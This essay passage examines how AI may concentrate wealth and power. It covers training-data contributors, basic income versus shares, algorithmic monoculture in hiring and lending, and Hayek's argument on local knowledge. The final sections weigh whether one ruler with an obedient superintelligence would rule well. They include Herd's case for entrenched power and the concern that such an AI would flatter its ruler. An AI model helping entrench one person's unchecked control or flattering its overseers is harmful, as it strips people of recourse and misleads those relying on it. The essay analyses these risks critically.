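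Nozick's theory also requires people to correct past injustices. The legitimacy of an AI company's fortune therefore depends on how the company obtained what it needed, including the writing it used to train its models.

### "Almost by accident"

Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that Amodei sees "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading the fastest-growing AI companies, and that he said power had become concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident". He was talking about power, but the same randomness affects money, since founders usually own large stakes in their companies. This weakens a common defense of large fortunes, that their owners deserve them.

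Amodei wasn't saying that company leaders did nothing. They worked hard and took risks, but so did many scientists whose fields didn't suddenly become worth trillions of dollars. If people deserve rewards for effort, those scientists deserve about as much.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, from brute luck, which people could not reasonably have avoided. A founder who left a safe job for a risky start-up that succeeded had good option luck, and it seems fair for her to keep some of the winnings. A translator who trained for years before language models could translate had bad brute luck. But option luck often depends on brute luck, because few people have the talent, education and contacts to make the founder's gamble.

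Nozick doesn't object to wealth that comes from luck, because he thinks people can be entitled to things they don't deserve, such as a lottery prize. But a lottery is easier to accept when the losers can still earn a living. If Trammell and Patel are right, income in a fully automated economy would depend mostly on what people's ancestors had owned and saved, and have almost nothing to do with merit. They think this should make redistribution easier, because governments would no longer have to reward hard work.

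Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That could do a great deal for people who have too little. But a founder with $10 billion would still have $2 billion and would decide who received the other $8 billion.

### The people who wrote the training data

Language models learned from text by journalists, novelists, programmers and people posting on internet forums, most of whom received nothing for it. If people deserve income for what they contribute, these writers have a claim to a share of the gains. They may also have a claim if wealth must be justly acquired, since Vincent and colleagues note that AI companies have trained models on scraped and sometimes pirated material.

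AI companies can reply that people also learn from what they read without owing the writer a share of their salary. They can also borrow from Nozick, who asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted the juice. Similarly, one person's forum posts make almost no difference to a model trained on trillions of words. But although no single contributor is necessary, people outside the companies wrote nearly all of those words, and a language model could not have learned to write without them.

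Paying each contributor individually would not achieve much. If an AI company split $10 billion a year equally among a billion people, each would get $10. Vincent and colleagues instead want organisations of writers, researchers and others to bargain collectively over how companies may use their work, what the companies must report and how much they should pay. This would give contributors some say as well as some money. The organisations could be illegal cartels under competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to declare them lawful. They admit that organisations of workers can become harmful cartels too. Bargaining works better for new material, because companies already have copies of the old.

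### Steps towards a capital singularity

Vincent and colleagues think such bargaining could prevent a "capital singularity", their term for the most extreme concentration of capital. Some steps in their argument are better supported than others.

The first two, that copying is cheap and that producers therefore earn too little in a competitive market, are standard economics. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. But societies have often found ways around the problem, such as copyright, patents and the American government's huge spending on research during the Cold War.

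Some evidence supports the next step, that AI will reduce the supply of new public knowledge. A 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus* by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where people used ChatGPT less. Experienced users cut back as much as beginners, so the site wasn't losing only trivial questions. Vincent and colleagues add that volunteers may stop contributing if they think their work mainly enriches AI companies, and that businesses may keep more of their discoveries secret. But one website is a small part of human knowledge, and AI systems can also make discoveries, particularly in fields like mathematics where a computer can check the answer.

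It is less certain that the advantage will pass to whoever has the most capital. Suppose AI helps both a chemist in Lagos and a large drug company find a promising compound in published papers. Only the company can afford clinical trials. In software, however, AI also makes it cheaper to act on an idea, so a programmer may need less money than before to compete with a large company.

The last step is mostly conjecture. Vincent and colleagues argue that every combination of companies would be more powerful than its parts, so there would be no natural limit to concentration. They don't test this, and large companies have often become slow and badly run. Competition authorities can also block mergers. But Vincent and colleagues do identify a danger that Trammell and Patel don't, which is that people who own equal amounts can still delegate their decisions to one agent.

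### If everyone is rich

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that inequality doesn't matter morally as long as everyone has enough. If AI made everyone rich, nobody could complain of having too little. Suppose total income in the example rises a hundredfold instead of threefold. The poorest half would become about 44 times richer, and it would be hard to feel sorry for them just because the richer half became 108 times richer.

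Frankfurt seems right that the gap does no harm in itself when it only affects how many cars people own. But some goods remain scarce however rich everyone becomes. Trammell mentions natural beaches and contests such as lawsuits, marketing and war, where success depends on how much you spend compared with your opponent. A tenant who becomes 44 times richer can hire much better lawyers than before, but she may be more likely to lose a dispute with a landlord who has become 108 times richer.

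Abundance alone wouldn't give people a say either. A slave whose kindly master gave him a palace would still be a slave. Wealth might also be easier to lose for good. Trammell and Patel point out that if nobody could earn a living by working, a family that spent its capital could never earn it back.

### A cheque or a share

Governments could tax the gains from AI and use the money to pay everyone a basic income. In the example, a modest tax was enough to triple the poorest half's income, so a basic income could reduce poverty and, at higher tax rates, inequality. But it would leave people dependent on whoever is in power, a concern Imas shares with Kulveit and colleagues.

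Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, because the state was short of money, and Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that he could. Voters were angry, and his successor campaigned on restoring the full amount. But most voters also had jobs. If the dividend had been their only income and the governor had controlled an automated police force, their anger would have been less of a threat to him.

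Imas sees advantages in giving people capital instead, because courts can enforce a shareholder's property rights. In the example, the poorest half would keep its 12.8% of total income if its share of capital income rose from 2% to 11%. It is hard to know which shares to give people, since today's leading AI company could be worthless in ten years. Trammell suggests that the government could use a broad tax to buy shares and distribute them.

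People who receive shares can also sell them. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for very little, and a small number of businessmen ended up controlling much of Russian industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a family from using its shares to pay for an operation. Trammell and Patel suggest it might be necessary to limit how fast people may spend their capital.

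Even shares that nobody can sell may give their owners little control, because executives and fund managers can still make nearly all the decisions. Trammell and Patel think it would be more efficient for the state to own the capital and divide the income equally. But whoever controlled the state would then have power over everyone's income, and Trammell and Patel suggest that avoiding this is the main reason to keep capital privately owned.

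Shared ownership therefore addresses the complaint about having no say better than cash does, but only if people can vote their shares, dismiss the managers and rely on independent courts. Even then, a government determined to take the shares could change the law.

### People outside the country

Both proposals usually cover only people within one country. The Philippines has well over a million call-centre workers, many of whom answer calls for American companies. If an American AI system takes their jobs, an American basic income will not replace their wages, and they cannot vote for the American politicians who might extend it to them.

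Trammell and Patel expect automation to slow or end poor countries' catch-up with rich ones. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster, because foreign machines and methods could make their many workers much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, investors have little reason to build factories where labour is cheap, and each country's income will depend mainly on how much capital it already has. Natural resources would help some countries, but they account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

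Rawls did not apply the difference principle between countries. He thought rich societies should help poor ones only until the poor ones could support just institutions. Other philosophers, including Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, argued that the world economy affects people's lives so deeply that its rules must also be fair to the worst-off. AI strengthens their case. The people who wrote the training data live all over the world, so if contributors have a claim to some of the gains, that claim doesn't depend on their nationality. Rawls also thought a country's wealth depended mainly on its political culture and institutions, but a well-governed country could still fall behind if it entered the AI era with little capital.

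Poor countries could buy shares in AI companies. Norway's state fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so a government can in principle give its citizens a stake in companies based elsewhere. But Norway had oil money to invest, and a country that needs its revenue for schools and hospitals has little left for shares. International taxes could fund some of these purchases and would also make taxes on capital harder to escape. Trammell and Patel think agreements on such taxes will become harder to reach, because the country that attracts the most capital might eventually outgrow all the others combined, and the others would then be unable to make it pay.

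## When one system decides for everyone: shared errors and lost local knowledge

Giving everyone shares in AI companies would not change how those companies' systems make decisions. If every bank used the same system to assess loans, they would all reject a reliable borrower whom the system misjudged, even if she owned part of the company that built it. This could happen without anyone being greedy or malicious.

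Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes a similar case in hiring. Kyle Behm applied to one employer after another, and all of them rejected him. He eventually learned that they were using the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition. A prejudiced manager at one of these companies could have kept him out of only that job.

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on very similar ones, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. A flaw that would otherwise affect a few decisions then affects nearly all of them.

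### Five lenders and a million borrowers

Suppose people who would repay a loan apply to the same five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 20% of them. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse a given person is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.032%. If they share one system, they all make the same mistakes, and the chance is 20%.

| | Five independent lenders | One shared system |
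|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People with at least one wrong refusal | 672,320 | 200,000 |
| People whom all five refuse | 320 | 200,000 |

A regulator who checked the lenders one at a time would find that each made 200,000 mistakes, whether they shared one system or decided independently. Independent lenders spread their mistakes over many more people, but nearly all of those people can borrow from another lender.

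*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues, calls this "outcome homogenisation". The paper measures it by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. The five lenders score 1 if they are independent and 625 if they share a system. In the paper's tests on standard datasets, outcomes were also more homogeneous when deciders merely trained their models on the same data. Results were mixed when developers adapted the models from one large general-purpose model, and depended on how they adapted it.

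### When exclusion becomes a wrong

Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by a single employer usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but he doesn't owe it to applicants to run his business well. If he rejects people because of their race, he does wrong them, but not because his rule is arbitrary.

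They think the shoelace rule is different if most employers adopt it, because people with the wrong shoelaces then can't find work. Anything that shuts people out of so much of life needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that does predict good work may be unjustified if the exclusion is severe enough. The severity depends on how many decision-makers use the rule and what they control, so a shared system that misjudges your taste in films does you little harm.

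Machine learning can produce arbitrary rules that nobody chose. One system trained to recognise pneumonia in lung scans relied partly on the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance, so the rule worked until the system processed scans from other hospitals. An audit that compares men with women, or black applicants with white ones, can miss a rule like this because the people the rule excludes may have nothing else in common.

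Courts that use COMPAS, the risk score in Lazar's example, also share one system's faults. The calculation for lenders doesn't apply directly to defendants, because a defendant can't take his case to five courts and accept the best offer. But when judges assess risk in their own ways, a judge who is too harsh on some kind of defendant stands out from her colleagues. If they all rely on a score with the same fault, they have fewer independent assessments to compare it with, so the fault is harder to notice.

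### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers, most of them large. The records cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics compared their play with that of at least 50 people already doing the job, and recommended 58% of applications. Employers would probably reject the rest without reading them.

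Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from pymetrics for any of them. If each position had independently turned away half its applicants, the figure would have been about 0.1%. One reason for the gap is that the company reused each person's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance in March could still count against someone in December. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other.

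For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and some may be rejected everywhere because they are less suited to the work. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

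To see what would have happened if people had applied more widely, they also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 models. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and for a more realistic range of positions, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

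The same study found that averages can hide harm to groups. American regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Pymetrics passed this test across all positions combined, recommending 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11% of positions failed for black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of black applicants' applications.

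*Monocultural Biases* (2026) points out that discrimination against black applicants has varied a great deal from one American employer to another. The worst employers still harmed the people they turned away, but those people could apply elsewhere. If employers all come to rely on language models with the same biases, applicants would face those biases wherever they applied, which would be a new pattern of exclusion.

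### Different models, same mistakes

Employers could try to avoid this by buying their models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much that would help. In one of their datasets, 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

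Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The models in the study are now old, and if the pattern has continued, today's much better models may make even more similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. Some of those CVs were surely poor matches for the kind of job all the firms were filling, and good recruiters would have agreed in rejecting them. Still, the result weakens the case that having several competing AI companies will be enough to give people a second chance.

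### Only so many jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If two firms with one vacancy each rank three candidates identically, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first had rejected. One person is left without a job, as would also happen if the firms had used different rankings. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared system changes who is unemployed, but not how many people are.

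This is a good objection to applying the lenders' arithmetic to jobs, but it doesn't apply to decisions without a fixed number of places. A bank can lend to everyone it considers safe, and a benefits office should pay everyone who qualifies, so when either wrongly refuses someone, nobody else gets the loan or benefit instead.

Even in hiring, it matters if the same people are rejected every time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would account for new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. Both points are true in principle. But someone who can't get a first job has no recent work to count, and pymetrics didn't reassess applicants' game play for most of a year. Nobody seems to have measured whether shared screening makes long spells of unemployment more common.

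### If the shared system is better

A shared system might make far fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. If it wrongly refused only 5% of the million borrowers, total wrong refusals would fall from 1,000,000 to 250,000. But 50,000 people would still be unable to borrow from anyone, compared with 320 under the five less accurate but independent lenders. The shared system would need an error rate of 0.032% to bring that number down to 320.

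Which measure matters more depends on how much harm a refusal does. If a refusal wastes only an afternoon, it is better to have many refusals that people can get around. If each mistake is serious in itself, as when a doctor misses a cancer, the more accurate system is usually better, though patients would lose some of the value of a second opinion. Real lenders share many prejudices, so the true figure for separate lenders would be well above 320.

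Sharing an algorithm can make decision-makers less accurate as a group even when it makes each of them more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that two firms may each do best by adopting a slightly better shared algorithm, but together hire worse people than if each had kept its own. This happens because two separate assessments contain more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan think the loss is usually modest, because a firm that can profit from an independent assessment will pay for one. They also note that a single system could average many assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, such a system chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

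A single system is easier to correct once somebody notices a mistake. Retraining a thousand prejudiced loan officers would take years, whereas a company that finds a prejudice in its model can fix it for every bank at once. But an update can spread a new mistake just as quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but customers had to repair many of the machines by hand.

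A mistaken refusal is harder to notice than a mistaken approval. A bank finds out that a borrower is unreliable when he stops paying, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Another bank might lend to the same applicant and show that the refusal was a mistake. If all banks use the same system, none of them will, and the system's records will seem to confirm its judgement. The applicant may have a right to contest the decision but no evidence that it was wrong.

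Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people may abandon it and never discover their mistake. Over 1,000 choices, people who all shared one record were worse at finding the better option than people in separate groups that each kept their own. Some central systems deliberately try uncertain options, but their users have little reason to want this, since few employers would accept a candidate who looked worse so that other employers could learn something.

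### Several models under one owner

Creel and Hellman suggest choosing among models at random. Several models are often equally accurate overall but fail different people. One might pick out nine of ten qualified applicants and miss Juan, while another finds Juan and misses Alice. Using either one everywhere shuts out Juan or Alice for no good reason. If the system instead picks one of the models at random for each decision, both have a chance, and the employers lose little or nothing.

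One company could do this for the whole market. Suppose it ran five models that made independent mistakes, each with an error rate of 20%, and picked one at random for every application. About 8,600 of the million borrowers would be rejected by all five lenders, rather than 200,000. If it instead gave each lender a different model permanently, the number would fall to 320. So shared error alone isn't an argument for dispersing ownership. The experiments with language models also suggest that dispersed ownership doesn't guarantee varied decisions.

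But ownership affects who has a reason to keep decisions varied. A small lender can make money from good borrowers whom its rivals overlook. A company that supplies every lender saves money by running one model instead of five, and it loses few customers if 200,000 people have nowhere else to go. Hedden and Raghavan's reassurance about market forces also depends on firms being free to look for their own information. A regulator could require variety, but it would have to check that the five models failed different people.

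### What the person on the spot knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a more general reason to distrust central deciders in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that a planning board could not run an economy efficiently because it would need knowledge that is scattered among many people, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty, or what surplus stock a shop could use if deliveries stopped. Much of this knowledge is out of date before anyone can report it, and people can't put some of it into words. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, guided by prices that reflect what everyone else knows.

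Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* whether AI removes this obstacle. They imagine a chain of cafés where either headquarters or the local managers could own the premises and ovens. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés, which makes everyone's work more valuable. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she can still profit from that knowledge if she falls out with headquarters. As long as only she has that knowledge, headquarters can't do much with the ovens without her cooperation, and local ownership is more efficient.

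AI can turn much of what the manager knows into data by learning from sales records, transcripts and recordings of skilled people at work. Headquarters can then copy that knowledge and no longer depends on her for it. Headquarters also used to be limited in how much information it could take in at once, even when more was available, and AI greatly raises that limit.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive a condition under which central ownership is certain to produce more:

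λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

There are N cafés, and headquarters can keep track of K of them. Coordination makes extra effort λ times as productive, and a manager could get a fraction α of the value of her extra effort without headquarters. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make extra effort about six times as productive if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

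The model is deliberately simple and assumes that coordination helps every café equally. It also measures total output, not how people divide it or who has a say. Still, the mechanism fits some of the history. In the 1980s, a central computer system at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Computers contributed to this rise, as did cheap imports and mergers.

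Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions might stay dispersed. People may remain better at rare cases on which there is little data, such as an unusual disease. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Machines, like people, will face situations that no contract covers, and somebody nearby may have to act. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would do it equally well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the practical reasons to apply to less and less of the economy if AI keeps improving, and that seems right.

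The economist Daron Acemoglu is less sure that AI can overcome Hayek's objection. In a column reprinted as Addis Fortune's *View From Arada* (2026), he quotes Hayek's remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". This is too strong for a café manager's knowledge, because sales records capture a good deal of it. But Acemoglu also reads Hayek as writing about how people create knowledge, and the objection is stronger there. Sales records don't show what customers would have bought if a manager had tried something odd. Headquarters could run its own experiments, but it would choose them all from one point of view. And a manager who expects headquarters to copy her discoveries has less reason to experiment.

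Central control can do harm even where it is more efficient. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) warn in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* that centralising information makes it easier to centralise authority, which can bring inequality and corruption. Once headquarters has copied a café manager's knowledge, the manager can no longer bargain by threatening to take it to a competitor.

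AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that much of a chain's expertise is at headquarters, in marketing, supply and forecasting. If AI makes that expertise cheap, a café owner may not need a chain. He points to the many small sellers who already run their own businesses while using platforms such as Shopify for payments and logistics. Goldfarb accepts that this depends on several competing models being widely available, and that making powerful tools widely available also gives more people the means to launch cyberattacks.

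Independent café owners who only follow an AI model's advice are not making their own decisions. If 10,000 of them followed the same model's advice on what to cook, whom to hire and which customers to trust with credit, they would all repeat its mistakes, even though they owned separate businesses.

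## What unchecked rulers would do

A ruler with enough power can harm people deliberately, or because he doesn't care what happens to them. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. She argues that democracy usually stops small groups of extremists from doing this, because a democratic government needs the support of a large part of the population.

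Hadshar fears that AI could remove this protection, and gives three reasons to expect rulers to govern badly. People who are willing to seize power are probably worse than average (selection). Holding power may make them worse (corruption). If AI secured their position, nobody could remove them or correct their mistakes (entrenchment). Unlike the objection to the kindly master, this argument includes predictions about how rulers behave, and researchers have tested some of them.

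### Who reaches the top

In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) looked for selection in five studies with 1,366 people. In one, 204 students rolled a die twice in private and got a raffle ticket for every point they reported. Students who described themselves as dominant, for instance by agreeing that "others know it is better to let me have my way", reported higher scores. Since dominance doesn't affect how a die lands, some of them had probably lied.

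In another study, by Kim and Guinote, 179 employees threw a virtual die five times and needed at least 14 points to qualify for better-paid work. The die was programmed to give everyone a total of 12, but 35% claimed 14 or more. Employees with authority at work were more dominant than the others and cheated more. But when Kim and Guinote gave people power at random, those people didn't become more dishonest or more willing to excuse dishonesty. They suggest that powerful people who cheat may have been dishonest before they gained power.

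The data support this only weakly. After controlling for dominance, the link between authority and cheating was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate fell only from 0.36 to 0.30, so dominance explained little of the link. Lying about a die roll as a supervisor is also very different from what Pol Pot did as a ruler.

Seizing a country probably selects for cruelty much more strongly than winning an election does, because it requires breaking the law, betraying colleagues and perhaps ordering killings. Suppose 1% of people would make cruel rulers. If they were no likelier than anyone else to end up in control, the risk of a cruel ruler would be 1%. If they were 11 times as likely, it would be 10%, and if they were 50 times as likely, it would be 34%. Nobody knows how much likelier they are.

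Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, debates the writer cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026). Herd points out that people often gain power because others trust them, but he accepts that good people might refuse to take over even if they could do it without bloodshed, which would leave the opportunity to people with fewer scruples. He thinks a trusted AI adviser could talk the good people out of their reluctance, but it could presumably do the same for anyone else.

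### What power does to people

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues appointed leaders at random to separate the effect of having power from any tendency of corrupt people to gain it. In their first experiment, 162 students divided real money between themselves and anonymous followers in the same room. A leader could keep the standard split, share more equally, or take 50 extra points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180. Leaders with the least power had an estimated 39% chance of choosing a selfish option, compared with 78% for those with the most.

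A second experiment had 168 leaders. Before learning who would lead, almost all participants said that a responsible leader would not take the selfish option. Among leaders who had said this, 47% of those with little power never took the selfish option in later rounds, compared with 19% of those who had received more power. Leaders who scored highly for honesty on a personality test were less selfish at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

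These effects are large, but power may not have changed what the leaders wanted. A leader with three followers took 20 points from each instead of 60 from one person, which may have seemed less cruel, and the fourth option offered a much bigger prize. The result is still a warning, because it suggests that people take more when they can, and rulers also face bigger temptations than other people.

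Evidence that power changes how people think has replicated poorly. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw an E on their own foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power over someone were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to others. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) retested ten psychological effects, including this one, using 2,696 people from 20 participant pools and 737 online. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists that replication as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried again and got an odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 means no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.33, so power could have had a moderate effect in either direction, or none.

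The wider literature is also mixed. A 2023 review, *On power and its corrupting effects*, argues that power makes people feel entitled and behave less ethically. But *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), which combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people, found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others. *When those who know do share* found, in five experiments with 1,305 people, that power did not make participants withhold useful information. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports that people in powerful roles were more willing than people in prestigious roles to prevent harm when doing so would damage their reputation.

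Marius van Dijke, a professor at the Rotterdam School of Management, and his colleagues think power amplifies people's existing traits, making unselfish people more helpful and selfish people less helpful. If they are right, the corrupting effect of power makes it more important who gets it, because power would do the most damage to the character of selfish people, who should never have had it.

### Famine, killing and growth

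Participants in laboratory experiments hold power for about an hour, and the experimenter can take it back. The best evidence about rulers with power over millions of people comes from comparing countries.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Voters punish governments that let people starve, and a free press tells the government that people are starving. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. According to Sen, the government believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did, and about 30 million people died. The political scientist Olivier Rubin has disputed Sen's claim, citing food crises in democratic India, Malawi and Niger. Elections do less to reduce ordinary poverty. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India had 3.9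 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's death rate.

Autocracies are also more likely to commit mass murder. In a 2003 article, Barbara Harff examined 126 cases of civil war and political collapse between 1955 and 1997 and found that genocide or political mass murder was about three and a half times as likely to follow under an autocracy as under a democracy. Benjamin Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2004) argues that such killing usually begins with a small group of leaders who see it as a way to reach another goal, and that it doesn't require widespread public hatred.

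The economic differences are smaller. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20% over 25 years. Some autocracies have grown very fast, but their economies depend more on who is in charge. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth often changed after these deaths, mainly in autocracies.

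These comparisons support the argument from bad rule better than the experiments do. But all these autocrats could lose power, depended on other people's work, and often had bad information. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence might have none of these problems.

### The case for secure power

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026) argues that this difference could reverse the usual lesson of history about unchecked rulers. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) A king who lost his throne risked torture and death for himself and his family, so he had reason to strike first. He needed other people's labour and land, so he had reason to exploit them. His courtiers flattered him, so he rarely learned what his policies did.

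Herd thinks these pressures caused most of the suffering under past rulers, and that sadism caused little of it. He gives the example of Russian nobles, who exploited their serfs for money, with some of the worst abuses happening when a noble faced financial ruin. He blames many other deaths on incompetence. One Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he severely damaged production for years. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes by Hadshar, similarly argues that power corrupts a ruler's understanding of the world rather than his values.

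Herd argues that competition for power corrupts people, while holding power securely "probably purifies" them. On this view, a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, could get an honest answer to any question, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd also believes that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that character improves in good circumstances. Herd therefore expects the ruler to hear criticism, discuss it with his AI and become a better person over decades or centuries.

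He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99% and the chance of a horrible one at 1 to 10%. The horrible outcome would come from a ruler who is extremely sadistic or lacks empathy. He stresses that these are guesses and that he would prefer nobody to build such an AI until people have better plans. He accepts the risk mainly because he thinks giving everyone an equally dangerous AI would be worse.

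Some evidence fits his account. If Valentino is right that leaders kill to achieve other goals, a ruler who could achieve those goals without killing would have less reason to kill. Material security may also make people a little kinder. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that Junhui Wu and colleagues combined more than 1,100 results and found that people of higher social class were slightly more generous and cooperative. And in the experiment described in *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior*, people behaved dishonestly to gain power. But they were more honest when power was balanced, which does not support giving all of it to one person.

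Herd's figures also depend on what counts as good. His "fairly good" outcomes include a future locked permanently into traditional values, as long as everyone is happy. Lazar would object that only the ruler had chosen those values.

### One king, two countries

In his half of the debate, cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse when those people have less power to resist. His best example is Leopold II, who ruled both Belgium and the Congo. Leopold was good to the Belgians, who had a parliament, but in the Congo, which he owned personally, his agents killed and mutilated people to make others collect rubber. His character cannot explain the difference, because he ruled both places at the same time.

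Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone to get it. cousin_it answers that being useless to a ruler doesn't protect people either. The early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and drove them off their land. A ruler with resources to spare might keep some people in comfort, but he could also create new creatures he liked better. Even a ruler who wanted to do good could impose his religion on everyone, or conversion therapy on gay people.

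cousin_it also doubts that the ruler would have an honest adviser. Rulers have always liked yes-men, and cousin_it thinks the US government showed the same preference when it demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. Herd expects that a superintelligence would flatter its ruler only if he asked it to, and that he would remember having asked. But he concedes in a footnote that people tend to avoid anyone who raises uncomfortable questions, and that this could lead rulers to ask for flattery.

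### Would a secure ruler become a better person?

Herd's claim that security improves people is his most original and the one with the least evidence behind it. No ruler has ever had the kind of security he describes, so the claim can't be tested against history. A reader who commented on the debate thinks comfort is more likely to make people complacent, because moral progress often comes from hardship and unpleasant emotions, which a ruler could avoid. The reader imagines a three-year-old ruler who gets everything he asks for and never matures unless he asks to. An AI might guide him towards the broadly libertarian and utilitarian outlook that Herd expects most people to reach, but it could as easily guide him towards Confucianism or Scientology.

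Herd replied that he doesn't expect anyone's values to change, and that the average person's existing goodwill would be enough. This is easier to defend, but it drops the moral growth that his essay relied on to outweigh the effects of selection and the struggle for power. Without that growth, the outcome depends on what the ruler is like when he wins, just after the kind of competition that, by Herd's own account, makes people worse.

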